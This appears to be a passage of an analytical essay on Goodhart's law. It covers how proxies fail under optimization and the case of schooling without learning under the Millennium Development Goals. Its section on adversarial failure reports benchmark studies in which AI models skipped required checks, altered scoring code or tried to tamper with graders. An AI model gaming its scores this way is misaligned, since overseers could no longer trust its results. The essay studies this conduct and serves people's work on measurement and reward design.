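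A fixed wage works in this model because people will do some work without a bonus and are willing to divide it as the employer asks. An AI system trained only to maximize a score has no equivalent willingness, because without the score it has no objective.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a human version of option removal. An employer can get more work from someone by rewarding the work or by banning activities that compete with it, such as making personal phone calls or selling another firm's products on the side. The harder the work is to measure and reward, the more of these activities the employer should ban. They suggest this may be why bureaucracies have so many rigid rules.

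In one of their examples, the employer allows one private activity but bans another that would produce more value for any amount of time spent on it. The employer bans the second because the employee would spend too much time on it.

In their model, such a ban can be good for both sides. The model counts what the employee loses, and the fixed part of her wage can compensate her for it. The students and carers in the invented town have not agreed to any such bargain, and a system that maximizes the employment rate does not count their losses.

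## How indicators fail under selection: regressional, extremal and causal errors

The employment rate leaves out people's options, but it can be a rough guide to them, because places where more people work tend to have more employers, better transport and cheaper childcare. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways optimization can break such a link between an indicator and a goal, and several can happen at once. In a regressional failure, a high score is partly luck. In an extremal failure, scores go beyond the range in which anyone checked the link. In a causal failure, someone raises the indicator in a way that doesn't affect the goal. In an adversarial failure, someone with other aims manipulates the indicator.

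### Regressional failure

Suppose a ministry funds many job-training programmes and judges each by how many of its graduates have jobs a year later. As before, M = G + ξ. The goal G is how much a programme widens its graduates' options, M is its score on the job count, and the error ξ is everything else that affects the count, such as a factory opening nearby. Suppose also that G and ξ are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other, and that each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

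If a programme scores m, its G and ξ add up to m. Since the two have the same distribution, neither is likelier to account for the larger part, so their expected values are equal:

E[G | M = m] = E[ξ | M = m] = m/2

A programme that scores 3 therefore has an expected G of 1.5, and one that scores 2 has an expected G of 1. An official who hoped for a G of 3 will be disappointed but was still right to pick the programme that scored 3, because a higher score always means a higher expected G. The error can do harm only indirectly, for instance if the ministry paid a price that only a G of 3 would justify.

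Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a more general formula. When both means are zero, it is

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. A programme with 20 graduates has a larger error variance than one with 2,000, because a few lucky hirings change its hiring rate a lot. If Var(G) is 1, a small programme with an error variance of 3 and a score of 3 has an expected G of 0.75. A large programme with an error variance of 0.25 and a score of 2 has an expected G of 1.6, so the ministry should prefer the large one.

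This kind of correction is a Bayes estimate, which combines a score with what we know about goals and errors in general. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give an example where it reverses the ranking of two options. G is a standard normal, and the error is either +10 or −10 with equal probability. A score of 9 almost certainly means that G is −1 and the error is +10, while a score of −8 almost certainly means that G is 2 and the error is −10, so the option with the lower score is almost certainly better. They warn that such estimates are often impossible to compute in practice and are only as good as the assumptions about the errors.

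More data removes only some of the error. Averaging over several years reduces the error from luck with factories, but not the error from the gap between having a job and having options. Suppose each accounts for half of an error variance of 1. An average score of 3 over ten years then implies an expected G of about 1.9, compared with 1.5 for the same score in a single year, but more years of data cannot raise it above 2.

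Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. If both are normal, the m/2 becomes m times

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance, which is negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps the multiplier positive. A stricter cut-off then always raises the expected goal, but the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers falls towards zero, so their scores barely indicate which of them do better on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this a benign Goodhart effect.

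Employment might not satisfy that assumption. People with few alternatives are more likely to take whatever job there is, so the error may be highest where options are narrowest. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, and a town that scores 3 has an expected G of −0.75, which is below average. In that case the employment rate was a bad proxy even before anyone set a target, and even modest independent evidence about people's options could have revealed this by then.

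### When very large errors are common

Very large errors are extremely rare when errors are normally distributed (a bell curve). They are much more common under a power law, where doubling the size of an error divides its probability by a fixed number. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that with normal errors, the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers falls to zero extremely slowly as selection becomes stricter. If the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, that correlation can become negative, so that higher scores among the top scorers tend to go with worse options.

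For example, suppose a goal G can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the error has a probability density that falls in proportion to 1/x^3.5. If such an error is at least x, its expected value is about 1.67x. Now keep only the options that score at least 10. An option with G = 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and its expected score is then about 16.7. An option with G = 1 needs an error of at least 9, and its expected score is then 16. Among the options that pass, the worse one scores higher on average because it needed a larger error, and under a power law the expected overshoot grows with the size of the error required.

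El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot the goal's expected value in this case as selection becomes stricter. It rises at first, then drops sharply, and ends where it would have been if someone had picked at random. They derive a rough limit on how selective one should be with errors like these. If the correlation between indicator and goal is 0.9, keeping less than about half of the options can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is about 14 per cent, and safely keeping only the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. The limit is looser if the goal also has a heavy tail. In one such example, the harm began only when selection kept about one option in four million.

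If the error also depends on the goal, hard selection can be much worse than picking at random. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which heavy-tailed errors tend to be largest where the goal is lowest. As the cut-off rises, the expected goal falls towards zero, its lowest possible value. In one version, raising the cut-off tenfold divides the expected goal by about a hundred. Oddly, it falls faster when very large errors are somewhat rarer.

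These results apply less directly to rates of employment or enrolment, which cannot exceed 100 per cent, so their errors are limited. They apply better to uncapped totals, such as hours spent in an app. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system with a measure of user satisfaction that underestimated how much past recommendations shape what a user wants. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. The version that scored highest on the measure had a true satisfaction score of 986, while the best version had a true score of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider this result suggestive rather than compelling because their model of the user is very simple.

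### Extremal failure

In the invented town of 100 adults, 70 would choose to work if childcare were available. Up to 70 per cent, the employment rate can rise because parents gain an option. Beyond that, it can rise only if jobs become more attractive or the alternatives get worse. A researcher with records from many similar towns, all with rates between 50 and 70 per cent, would find that employment and options rise together, but could not tell from those records that the pattern ends at 70.

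Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions of this failure. In the first, the researcher has fitted too simple a formula, such as a straight line to the beginning of a curve. In the second, which the town illustrates, the relationship itself changes at some point, as the relationship between height and wind speed does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Demski and Garrabrant find extremal failure especially worrying because it can come with little or no warning. Mild optimization of the indicator stays within the familiar range, so its success is poor evidence about what strong optimization will do.

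### Experiments on over-optimization

Most of the experimental evidence comes from training AI systems. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then adjust a chatbot to produce answers the reward model rates highly. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgement.

Collecting enough human judgements to study this would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used one large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels, and optimized against the proxies in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling, in which a system writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the system itself. They measured optimization by a distance d, the square root of a standard measure of how far the system's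 answers have shifted from the original ones. The gold score followed these curves:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The first term, α, sets how fast the score improves early on, and β sets how fast the damage builds up. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

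Simple regressional error can't produce such a fall, because under it the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length well past the point where it helps.

Larger proxy models and more data both reduced the damage. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much data helps, using a far larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40 per cent. Their theory also implies that developers risk over-optimizing if they let optimization pressure grow faster than log M.

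Fresh data can be more useful than a larger batch of old data because it covers the kinds of answers the system now gives. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model k times during optimization adds β × d × log k to the final gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The gain applies only to the β term and does not reduce regressional error. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise concludes that retraining slows over-optimization with diminishing returns.

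Optimizing a proxy doesn't always improve true performance before harming it. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained on a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. By the end, the model's answers were longer, with more citations and legal jargon, and accuracy on a set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 percentage points. But an imperfect proxy need not cause any decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overstates every result by the same amount, which is safe to use for choosing the top result because the ranking is still correct. Similarly, an employment office could overstate every town's figure by two percentage points and still rank the towns correctly.

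In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) worked with small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. They paired true rewards with proxies that resembled them to varying degrees, then optimized each proxy with increasing strength to see whether the true reward would rise and then fall. It did so in 19.3 per cent of the experiments.

They explain this geometrically, treating each way of behaving as a point in a solid with flat faces, and the proxy and the true reward as two directions in that space. If the angle between the directions is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction raises both at first. Once training reaches a face, it can only move along it, which may lower the true reward. The same reversal occurs in Neth's example when the spare resources run out.

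This picture also yields a rule for stopping early. The designer sets an upper limit, θ, on the angle between proxy and true reward, and training stops once the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below sin θ times the fastest possible rate. If θ is 30 degrees, training stops when the proxy is improving at less than half that rate. The rule prevented the fall in true reward in every experiment, but it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss is large because the rule guards against a fall in every possible true reward within θ of the proxy, and most of these would have kept rising. If the designer sets θ too low, the rule no longer guarantees that true reward won't fall. To apply the rule to employment, a ministry would have to estimate how far employment diverges from freedom, which requires the information about options that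 it lacks.

### Causal failure

Suppose a district runs evening classes for women and treats attendance as a sign of how freely women can move around. In villages with a safe bus service, women can go where they like, and more of them come to class. In a causal diagram, arrows run from the buses to both women's freedom and attendance, but no arrow runs from attendance to freedom.

If the district adds buses, both freedom and attendance rise. Once every village has good buses, the remaining differences in attendance come from other things, such as teacher quality, and no longer show where women are freer. Manheim and Garrabrant count this as a causal Goodhart effect, although it may leave everyone better off. If the district instead fines women who miss class, attendance rises but the bus service stays the same. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, because the district sets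 the indicator without changing what used to cause it.

They also describe intervening on a step between the goal and the indicator. Perhaps women who can travel freely sign up for more classes, and signing up leads to attendance. If an AI system signs everyone up automatically, attendance may rise without any woman becoming freer to travel.

In pure metric manipulation, the goal is unaffected and the effort is wasted. Enrolling children in schools that don't teach them to read can be a failure of this sort. The fine, a case of option removal, is a worse causal failure because it also makes staying at home more costly. In the diagram, it adds an arrow from the district's action to women's freedom, with a negative effect.

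A correct diagram may not be enough if the intervention is large. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an engineer who uses a good model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and builds so many in one area that they change the wind. An AI system that advises a whole country on careers could make the same mistake. It might correctly find that electricians have plenty of job offers, then steer so many people into the trade that offers become scarce.

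*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives a small example from language models. In an experiment by Wahi, changing a prompt raised the score for a model's stated reasons from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the model had copied the expected vocabulary and was no more precise at identifying defects. The right vocabulary usually results from understanding a defect, so a prompt that elicits the vocabulary directly can raise the score without improving the understanding.

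A trial could show which of attendance and freedom causes the other. The district could pay women to attend in some villages, chosen at random, and see whether women there begin to travel more for other purposes. A bigger survey could not show this, because it would only measure the correlation between attendance and freedom more exactly.

### Adversarial failure

People whose income depends on an indicator have a reason to manipulate it. A training company paid for each graduate who has a job can hire its own graduates for the week of the count. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

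*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be useful, and that Goodhart's law was not originally about regressional error. Both objections have some merit. Adversaries often work by causing one of the other failures, as Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge, and the central banks of the 1970s saw a relationship collapse, which noise alone would not explain. It is still useful to ask whether an adversary is involved, because an adversary will look for a way around each repair.

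AI systems can manipulate the record too. In 2022 Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their formulas might break down for models that could. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 later models on data-processing and programming tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a required check or altering the code that measured the result. The models took these shortcuts in between 0 and 13.9 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning, had the highest rate. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its design and initial training, had a rate of 0.6 per cent. This suggests that training on scores encourages the behaviour, although the two models also differ in other parts of their later training. Models with rates near zero on the standard tasks took more shortcuts on harder versions. Simple measures to close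 off the shortcuts cut the rate by 88 per cent without reducing the models' success at the tasks.

Newer results are more reassuring. *OWE-Bench* (2026) tests 14 models on long engineering tasks, and reviewers found attempts to exploit the scoring in 38 of 2,912 trials, or 1.3 per cent. Only eight of those attempts earned any reward, and no attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. The model that made such attempts most often, in 5.3 per cent of its trials, ranked in the middle.

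It is unclear whether stronger models are more prone to this. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites evidence that more capable agents often exploit flawed rewards more, but also a case in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimized less than one with 1 billion. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not infer a general effect of size, because the rates depend heavily on the task and set-up. The tasks in both benchmarks involved files and code rather than records about people. A system with permission to edit the employment register that determines its score would have similar shortcuts, but we cannot infer from these rates how often it would use them.

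Demski and Garrabrant suggest that as optimization pressure grows, the failures tend to appear in roughly this order: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. A pilot project that goes well under mild pressure may therefore reveal nothing about extremal or adversarial failures.

| Failure | Symptom in a functioning indicator | Would more data cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The programmes with the best employment rates widen people's options less than their scores suggest, but still more than average | Partly. Repeated counts average out luck, but not the lasting gap between having a job and having options |
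| Extremal | The rate passes any level on record, and people's options stop growing or start to shrink | Not data from the old range. New evidence about options at the new levels helps, with diminishing returns |
| Causal | Attendance rises after a fine or automatic sign-up, while women travel no more than before for other purposes | No, unless it comes from a trial or otherwise shows what causes what |
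| Adversarial | The official record improves, but independent checks find no change | Not if it comes from the people or system under assessment. Independent checks and limits on who can edit the record help more |

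## Schooling without learning under the Millennium Development Goals

Primary schooling is the best-documented case of a functioning that became a worldwide target. In 2000, United Nations member states adopted a declaration on ending poverty, which led to the eight Millennium Development Goals, with a deadline of 2015. Target 2.A was that all children would by then "be able to complete a full course of primary schooling".

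The target's phrase "be able to" describes a capability, but officials judged progress by functionings. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) calls the number of children out of school the flagship education indicator of the Millennium Development Goals period. *Change of Pace* (2017), an assessment of the goals, used primary school completion and the gender balance of enrollment. The target did not cover what children learned. This omission was a step back, as Pritchett and Sandefur point out in *Girls' Schooling and Women's Literacy* (2017). A 1990 declaration at Jomtien had already listed literacy, numeracy and problem solving among the things education should give people.

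Someone who learns to read gains options for the rest of her life. In London and Heidari's notation, reading is part of c, her personal characteristics, and it enlarges Q. A reading test comes closer to measuring a capability than an attendance register does, because it shows whether a person can read, whatever she chooses to do with the skill.

### Learning profiles

Pritchett and Sandefur used data on women aged 25 to 34 in 51 countries from the Demographic and Health Surveys, a long-running series of household surveys in poorer countries. Interviewers gave each woman who had not gone beyond primary school a card with a simple sentence, such as "Farming is hard work", in a language she chose. Pritchett and Sandefur counted her as literate if she could read the whole sentence. Interviewers did not test women who had attended secondary school, and Pritchett and Sandefur counted them all as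 literate.

From the results they calculated each country's learning profile, which is the share of people who have a skill at each number of school years completed. The steeper the profile, the more the share of people who can read rises with each extra year of school. On average across the 51 countries, about half of the women who had stopped at grade 6 could read the sentence. The figure was 97 per cent in Rwanda and about 12 per cent in Nigeria.

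The sentence test is very easy. In Jakarta, more than half of adults without a full secondary education scored below the lowest level of an international literacy assessment, while only 11 per cent of Indonesian women who had stopped at grade 8 failed the sentence test. A separate set of surveys in ten countries gave a similar average (49 per cent against 51) for people who had finished primary school. But the two sources gave 48 and 8 per cent for Ghana, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the figure for any one country.

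Pritchett and Sandefur then calculated how many more women would be literate if every woman had completed grade 6 and the learning profile had stayed the same:

gain = Σ a(g) × [s(6) − s(g)], summed over g = 0 to 5

Here a(g) is the share of women who stopped at grade g, and s(g) is the share of those women who can read. In Nigeria, 37.8 per cent of the women had never been to school, and 12 per cent of those who stopped at grade 6 could read. Sending all the women who had never been to school through grade 6 would have added 0.378 × 0.12, or about 4.5 percentage points, to the literacy rate. In Ethiopia, 69.7 per cent had never been to school, and 72.7 per cent of those who stopped at grade 6 could read, so the same step would have added about 51 points. Keeping women who left school early in class through grade 6 would have added a little more in both countries.

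| Country | Women who had not completed grade 6 | Could read, among those who stopped at grade 6 | Illiterate | Illiterate if all had completed grade 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 86% | 73% | 82% | 25% |
| Rwanda | 62% | 97% | 33% | 3% |
| Bangladesh | 63% | 33% | 67% | 51% |
| Nigeria | 43% | 12% | 58% | 53% |
| Egypt | 36% | 18% | 42% | 37% |
| All 51 countries, weighted by population | 54% | 44% | 57% | 39% |

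The calculation of Nigeria's 53 per cent illiteracy rate assumes that everyone who went to secondary school can read. Without that assumption, the rate would be far higher.

Even these modest gains are probably overestimated. Children who struggle tend to leave school early, so part of the difference between grade 3 and grade 6 comes from their departure rather than from teaching. The calculation also assumes that schools could take in millions more pupils without the quality of teaching falling.

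Most children who cannot read may already be in school. Pritchett and Sandefur cite a study of South African twelve-year-olds by Nicholas Spaull and Stephen Taylor, in which 26 per cent were functionally illiterate and enrolled in grade 6, while 3 per cent were illiterate and had not reached that grade. A campaign to enrol the children missing from grade 6 would have reached about a tenth of those who were illiterate.

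None of this is yet a Goodhart effect, because the typical Nigerian woman in the data started school around 1990, a decade before the UN adopted its target. School completion was already a poor proxy for reading in Nigeria, and a good one in Rwanda, before anyone could have distorted it to meet Target 2.A.

### Whether the link weakened over time

To detect a Goodhart effect, we need to know whether the same amount of schooling came to indicate less learning as governments pushed enrolment up. *The Long-Run Decline of Education Quality in the Developing World* (Le Nestour, Moscoviz and Sandefur, 2022) reconstructs this history for 87 countries. It uses the same kind of reading test for adults born between the 1950s and the late 1990s to estimate how likely someone with five years of schooling was to be able to read.

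An older woman may have learned to read at a better school and since forgotten, so comparing older and younger women in one survey is not enough to show how school quality changed. Where a country had repeated surveys, the researchers could compare women born in the same year at different ages. They also assumed that no country's adults gained or lost literacy in large numbers for reasons unrelated to age or schooling. People who had never been to school could hardly read in any period, which supports that assumption.

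For women born in the 1960s and in the 1990s, the regional averages in the 2023 revision of the paper are:

| Region | Reached five years of school | Could read after five years | All women counted as literate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 42% → 67% | 66% → 43% | 43% → 64% |
| South Asia | 37% → 78% | 60% → 53% | 38% → 78% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 48% → 83% | 70% → 59% | 51% → 84% |
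| East Asia and Pacific | 69% → 94% | 87% → 85% | 80% → 95% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 77% → 95% | 89% → 85% | 86% → 97% |

The share of women who could read after five years of school rose by more than ten percentage points in only two countries. But far more women could read at the end of the period than at the beginning, because many more had been to school.

The last column probably overstates the rise in women's literacy. Like Pritchett and Sandefur, Le Nestour and colleagues counted everyone with secondary schooling as literate, but a few recent surveys that tested all adults show that this assumption is wrong in some places. As more women go on to secondary school, more of them are counted as literate without being tested. Still, it is hard to believe that there was no rise at all, since the rate doubled in South Asia.

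The researchers have already had to correct their account of India. The original version relied on surveys from 2005–06 and 2015–16. Among women born in the same year and with similar schooling, literacy was more than ten points lower in the second survey. The researchers attributed the drop to forgetting, which implied that older women had once read much better, and therefore that Indian schools had declined steeply. The economist Jean Drèze wrote to them that the Indian results looked suspicious. A third survey, in 2019–21, then showed no further drop, which would be hard to explain if forgetting had caused the large drop over the previous decade.

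Le Nestour and colleagues left out the first survey because they decided it had probably measured reading differently. This lowered the estimate for women born around 1970 by roughly 20 points and made the decline since then much smaller. In their account of the revision, Sandefur and a colleague at the Center for Global Development put the current figure for young Indian adults with five years of school at under 40 per cent, unchanged by the revision. The correction matters for the whole study because India has about a third of the population the study covers.

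A falling figure need not mean that any child learned less. When few girls go to school, those who do tend to come from families that can help them. Pritchett, in a commentary on a 2021 draft of the study, gives the example of Ethiopia, where only 4 per cent of women born in 1952 reached grade 5, and 97.5 per cent of those who stopped there could read. Among women born in 1996, 41.6 per cent reached grade 5, but only 68.2 per cent of those who stopped there could read, so school attendance had become a weaker sign of reading. Even if women who stayed longer read no better than those who stopped at grade 5, the share of all women who had both reached grade 5 and could read rose from about 4 to about 28 per cent.

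Le Nestour and colleagues tried to measure how much of the decline came from this change in who attended. They had no childhood test scores, so they used adult height, which reflects nutrition and health in early life. Women born in the 1960s who had been to school were on average 0.47 centimetres taller than women in general. For those born in the 1990s the difference was 0.27 centimetres, so schools were taking in a less privileged group. But women who had been to school were also getting slightly taller in absolute terms, which suggests that later pupils were no less healthy when they started. Adjusting for height or for the growth in enrolment reduced the decline but did not remove it. They acknowledge that they cannot say exactly how much of the decline the change in attendance explains.

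### False figures for enrolment and vaccination

All these results come from what people told interviewers about their own schooling. Ministries usually rely on reports from schools, which may have a reason to exaggerate.

*The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2014) compares official statistics with household surveys in Africa. Across 46 surveys in 21 countries, official figures showed about a third more growth in school enrolment than the surveys did, a difference of 3.1 percentage points, according to the Center for Global Development's summary, *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*. There was no such bias outside Africa.

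The gap between official and survey enrolment figures depended on how governments paid for schools. While parents paid fees, it was only 2.4 points. After countries abolished fees and began to give schools a grant for each pupil, it grew by roughly 10 points. Head teachers could now get more money, and perhaps another teacher, by adding names to the register. According to the Center for Global Development's *Seeing Like a State in Africa* (2013), the Kenyan education ministry's figures jumped when fees ended in 2003, but two independent surveys showed no rise.

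Sandefur and Glassman also found governments misleading foreign donors, as head teachers had misled governments in the school case. From 2000 the vaccine alliance Gavi offered poor countries $20 for each additional child who received all three doses of a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Gavi based the payments on the countries' own reports. Across 41 African countries, this led governments to overstate the share of vaccinated children by about 5 per cent.

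The evidence for a Goodhart effect in the school registers is strong. The registers were fairly accurate until funding depended on them, and then they increasingly overstated pupil numbers, which brought in more money. Independent surveys exposed this adversarial failure. But padded registers cannot explain the flat learning profiles, which come from surveys of women who had no grant to claim.

### Two accounts of free schooling in Kenya

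Researchers disagree about what abolishing school fees did in Kenya, even leaving aside false registers. The government ended fees in all public primary schools in January 2003 and replaced them with a grant of about $14 a pupil.

*Access, Sorting, and Achievement* (Lucas and Mbiti, 2012) studied the national examination taken at the end of grade 8. Since the reform applied everywhere at once, the paper compared districts where many pupils used to drop out with districts where few did, because free schooling could make a larger difference in the former. The paper estimates that the reform raised the number of pupils taking the exam by 3 per cent in 2003 and by 18 per cent in 2007, compared with 2002. In a district where the reform had an average effect, public schools had seven more pupils per teacher, an increase of about a quarter.

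Scores hardly fell despite the crowding. Lucas and Mbiti found losses of zero to 5 per cent of a standard deviation in the upper half of the results, where most pupils would have taken the exam anyway. They conclude that the reform made people better off. But their study covers only pupils who had started school before fees ended. The children who entered grade 1 because it was now free, and who made the early classes so large, would not reach the exam until 2010.

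*Why Did Abolishing Fees Not Increase Public School Enrollment in Kenya?* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2011) uses household surveys from 1997 and 2006. The share of primary-age children in public primary schools barely changed, from 71.2 to 71.6 per cent, while the share in private schools rose from 3.8 to 8.9 per cent. Public enrolment rose from 62 to 65 per cent among children whose household head had no education, but fell from 63 to 47 per cent among those whose household head had been to college or university. Private enrolment in the latter group doubled.

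Public schools received more from the new grants than they had lost in fees. Bold and colleagues argue that richer parents left because poorer children had arrived, and in their statistical model this accounts for the whole shift towards private schools.

| | Lucas and Mbiti | Bold and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Pupils taking the final primary exam | Primary-age children attending school |
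| Comparison | Districts with high and low dropout before the reform | The whole country in 1997 and 2006 |
| Main result | More pupils finished, with small losses in scores | No rise in public enrolment, and a move to private schools |
| Poorer families | More of their children reached the exam | More of their children attended public schools |

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. A girl who stays until grade 8 instead of dropping out in grade 6 adds to the number of exam takers, but if she started school late, as many Kenyan children did, she may be too old to count in Bold and colleagues' enrolment rate. Both studies also found that free schooling brought in children from less educated families.

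That last finding matters more than the total for judging capabilities. Free schooling gave poor children an option they had lacked without closing off any alternative, much like the childcare policy in the invented town. A minister who looked only at public enrolment, which stayed at 71 per cent, would have concluded that the reform did nothing.

### What schooling does without reading

A woman who spent six years in school and still cannot read may have gained something else there. Kaffenberger and Pritchett (2021), in *Effective investment in women's futures*, tried to separate the two. In surveys from 54 countries, they compared how many mothers had ever lost a child:

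| Schooling and reading | Mothers who had lost a child |
|---|---|
| No schooling, could not read | 38.5% |
| Six years of schooling, could not read | 32.4% |
| Six years of schooling, could read | 20.9% |

Schooling without reading was associated with a difference of about 6 points, and being able to read with a further 11.5 points. These comparisons are unadjusted, and women who learned to read may also have had richer parents or lived nearer to a clinic. When Kaffenberger and Pritchett adjusted for age, wealth and place, schooling and reading were about equally strongly associated with having fewer children and with fewer of them dying.

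The results were different for an index of women's say in their own lives, the outcome closest to a capability. The index covers matters such as whether a woman helps decide about her own health care and whether she thinks a husband may beat his wife. Reading was associated with an increase of 0.54 standard deviations in the index, while schooling without reading was associated with an increase of only 0.12, too small to distinguish from zero.

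The estimates for individual countries vary wildly, and some have an implausible sign. The method corrects for errors in the data by using the schooling and literacy of a woman's neighbours. This is valid only if the neighbours don't affect her life in other ways, and Kaffenberger and Pritchett do not claim that this is exactly true. They also cite one experiment whose results are consistent with theirs. In Cambodia, two kinds of scholarship kept children in school for about the same extra time, but only the kind awarded on merit improved their learning. Nine years later, only the merit scholarship had a measurable effect on their lives.

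So completing school has some value as a proxy even where few pupils learn to read, but its value for women's freedom to run their own lives seems to depend heavily on whether they can read.

### How much to blame on the target

Much of the decline happened too early for the Millennium Development Goals to have caused it. In sub-Saharan Africa, the share of women who could read after five years of school fell by about 24 percentage points between those born in the 1960s and those born in the 1990s. More than half of that fall had already appeared among women born in the 1980s, nearly all of whom started school before 2000. But the fall was steepest for women born in the 1990s, the younger of whom were in primary school when the target was in force.

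Governments had also been trying to raise enrolment long before 2000. Taylor (2013) describes drives for universal primary education in Africa in the 1960s and 1970s, and Kenny and Sumner trace the wording of the goal to declarations as early as 1934. A clean test of Goodhart's law would need a period in which nobody was trying to raise enrolment, and such a period is difficult to find.

The abolition of school fees comes closer to such a test, because trends can be compared before and after a known date. Le Nestour and colleagues examined 51 of these reforms in 27 countries. The share of people reaching grade 5 rose by 0.7 percentage points a year before the reforms and by 1.2 points a year afterwards. The literacy rate among people with five years of school was already falling by 0.2 points a year before the reforms. Afterwards it fell by 0.6 points a year for women and 1.1 for men. The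 literacy trend became significantly worse in 20 cases and better in 3, and did not change significantly in 27.

That is reasonable evidence that a strong push on enrolment weakened the link between enrolment and reading. It fits the definition of a Goodhart effect even if the link weakened partly because schools admitted children who found reading harder. But the reforms in the researchers' charts all date from before 2000, so they cannot be responses to Target 2.A.

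It is unclear whether the target changed how many children went to school. Clemens (2004) argued that family incomes and parents' education influence enrolment more than education policy does, and that successive international goals had ignored this. Friedman (2013), in *Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)*, found no general acceleration in the indicators after the UN declaration. McArthur and Rasmussen (2018) found that progress on most indicators did accelerate after 2000 in low-income countries and in sub-Saharan Africa. These results combine schooling with health, poverty and other matters, and a comparison of trends before and after 2000 also reflects other changes in those years. If the target had little influence on enrolment, it cannot have done much damage through enrolment.

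Ghana and Zambia show the difference between a poor indicator and a Goodhart effect. In the 2021 draft that Pritchett discusses, the share of women who could read after five years of school ended up at 13 per cent in Ghana and 23 per cent in Zambia. Ghana's share had risen slowly from an even lower level, so school completion had always been a poor guide to reading there. Zambia's share had fallen from 61 per cent. An official who chose completion as a proxy in Zambia in the 1960s would have had good evidence for it, but that evidence later went out of date.

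For most countries, the main fault of Target 2.A was that it relied on a proxy that was already weak. The padded registers are a clear Goodhart effect of per-pupil funding. The loss of reading during rapid expansion is partly a Goodhart effect of enrolment drives in general, though nobody has measured how much. Enrolling children in schools that teach badly is also a causal failure.

### From attendance targets to learning targets

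As early as 2006, *A Millennium Learning Goal* (Filmer, Hasan and Pritchett) reported that Mexico had already reached the target for primary completion, while half of its young people lacked minimal competence in mathematics. In Brazil, which was on track to reach the target, 78 per cent did. In 2015 the UN replaced the Millennium Development Goals with the Sustainable Development Goals, which run to 2030. Target 4.1 is that all girls and boys complete primary and secondary education "leading to relevant and effective learning outcomes".

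Statisticians have paid more attention to school completion than to learning, the other part of the new target. According to the UN Statistics Division, 77 per cent of children completed primary school in 2000, 84.5 per cent in 2015 and 88 per cent in 2024. The latest global estimate for reading is from 2019, when 58 per cent of pupils reached the minimum level at the end of primary school. Poor countries, where the problem is probably worst, also have the largest gaps in the data because they take part in comparable tests far less regularly than rich ones.

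The UN figures also show that completion can rise with little change in the share of children in school. The share of school-age children and teenagers out of school fell only from 17.4 per cent in 2015 to 16.8 per cent in 2024. The UN Statistics Division explains that enrolment surged in the late 1990s and early 2000s, teaching suffered in many countries, and large numbers of pupils had to repeat a year. Since then, the primary school repetition rate has fallen by about two-thirds on average, so more pupils reach the last grade.

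Fewer pupils may be repeating grades because they are learning more, or because a ministry has told schools to promote everyone. Le Nestour and colleagues found that an extra year of repetition was associated with literacy at grade 5 that was 12 points higher for women and 7 points higher for men, presumably because those pupils had spent longer in class. Changes in repetition did not explain the long decline in grade 5 literacy in their data, but they are still a reason not to take rising completion since 2015 as evidence of better schools.

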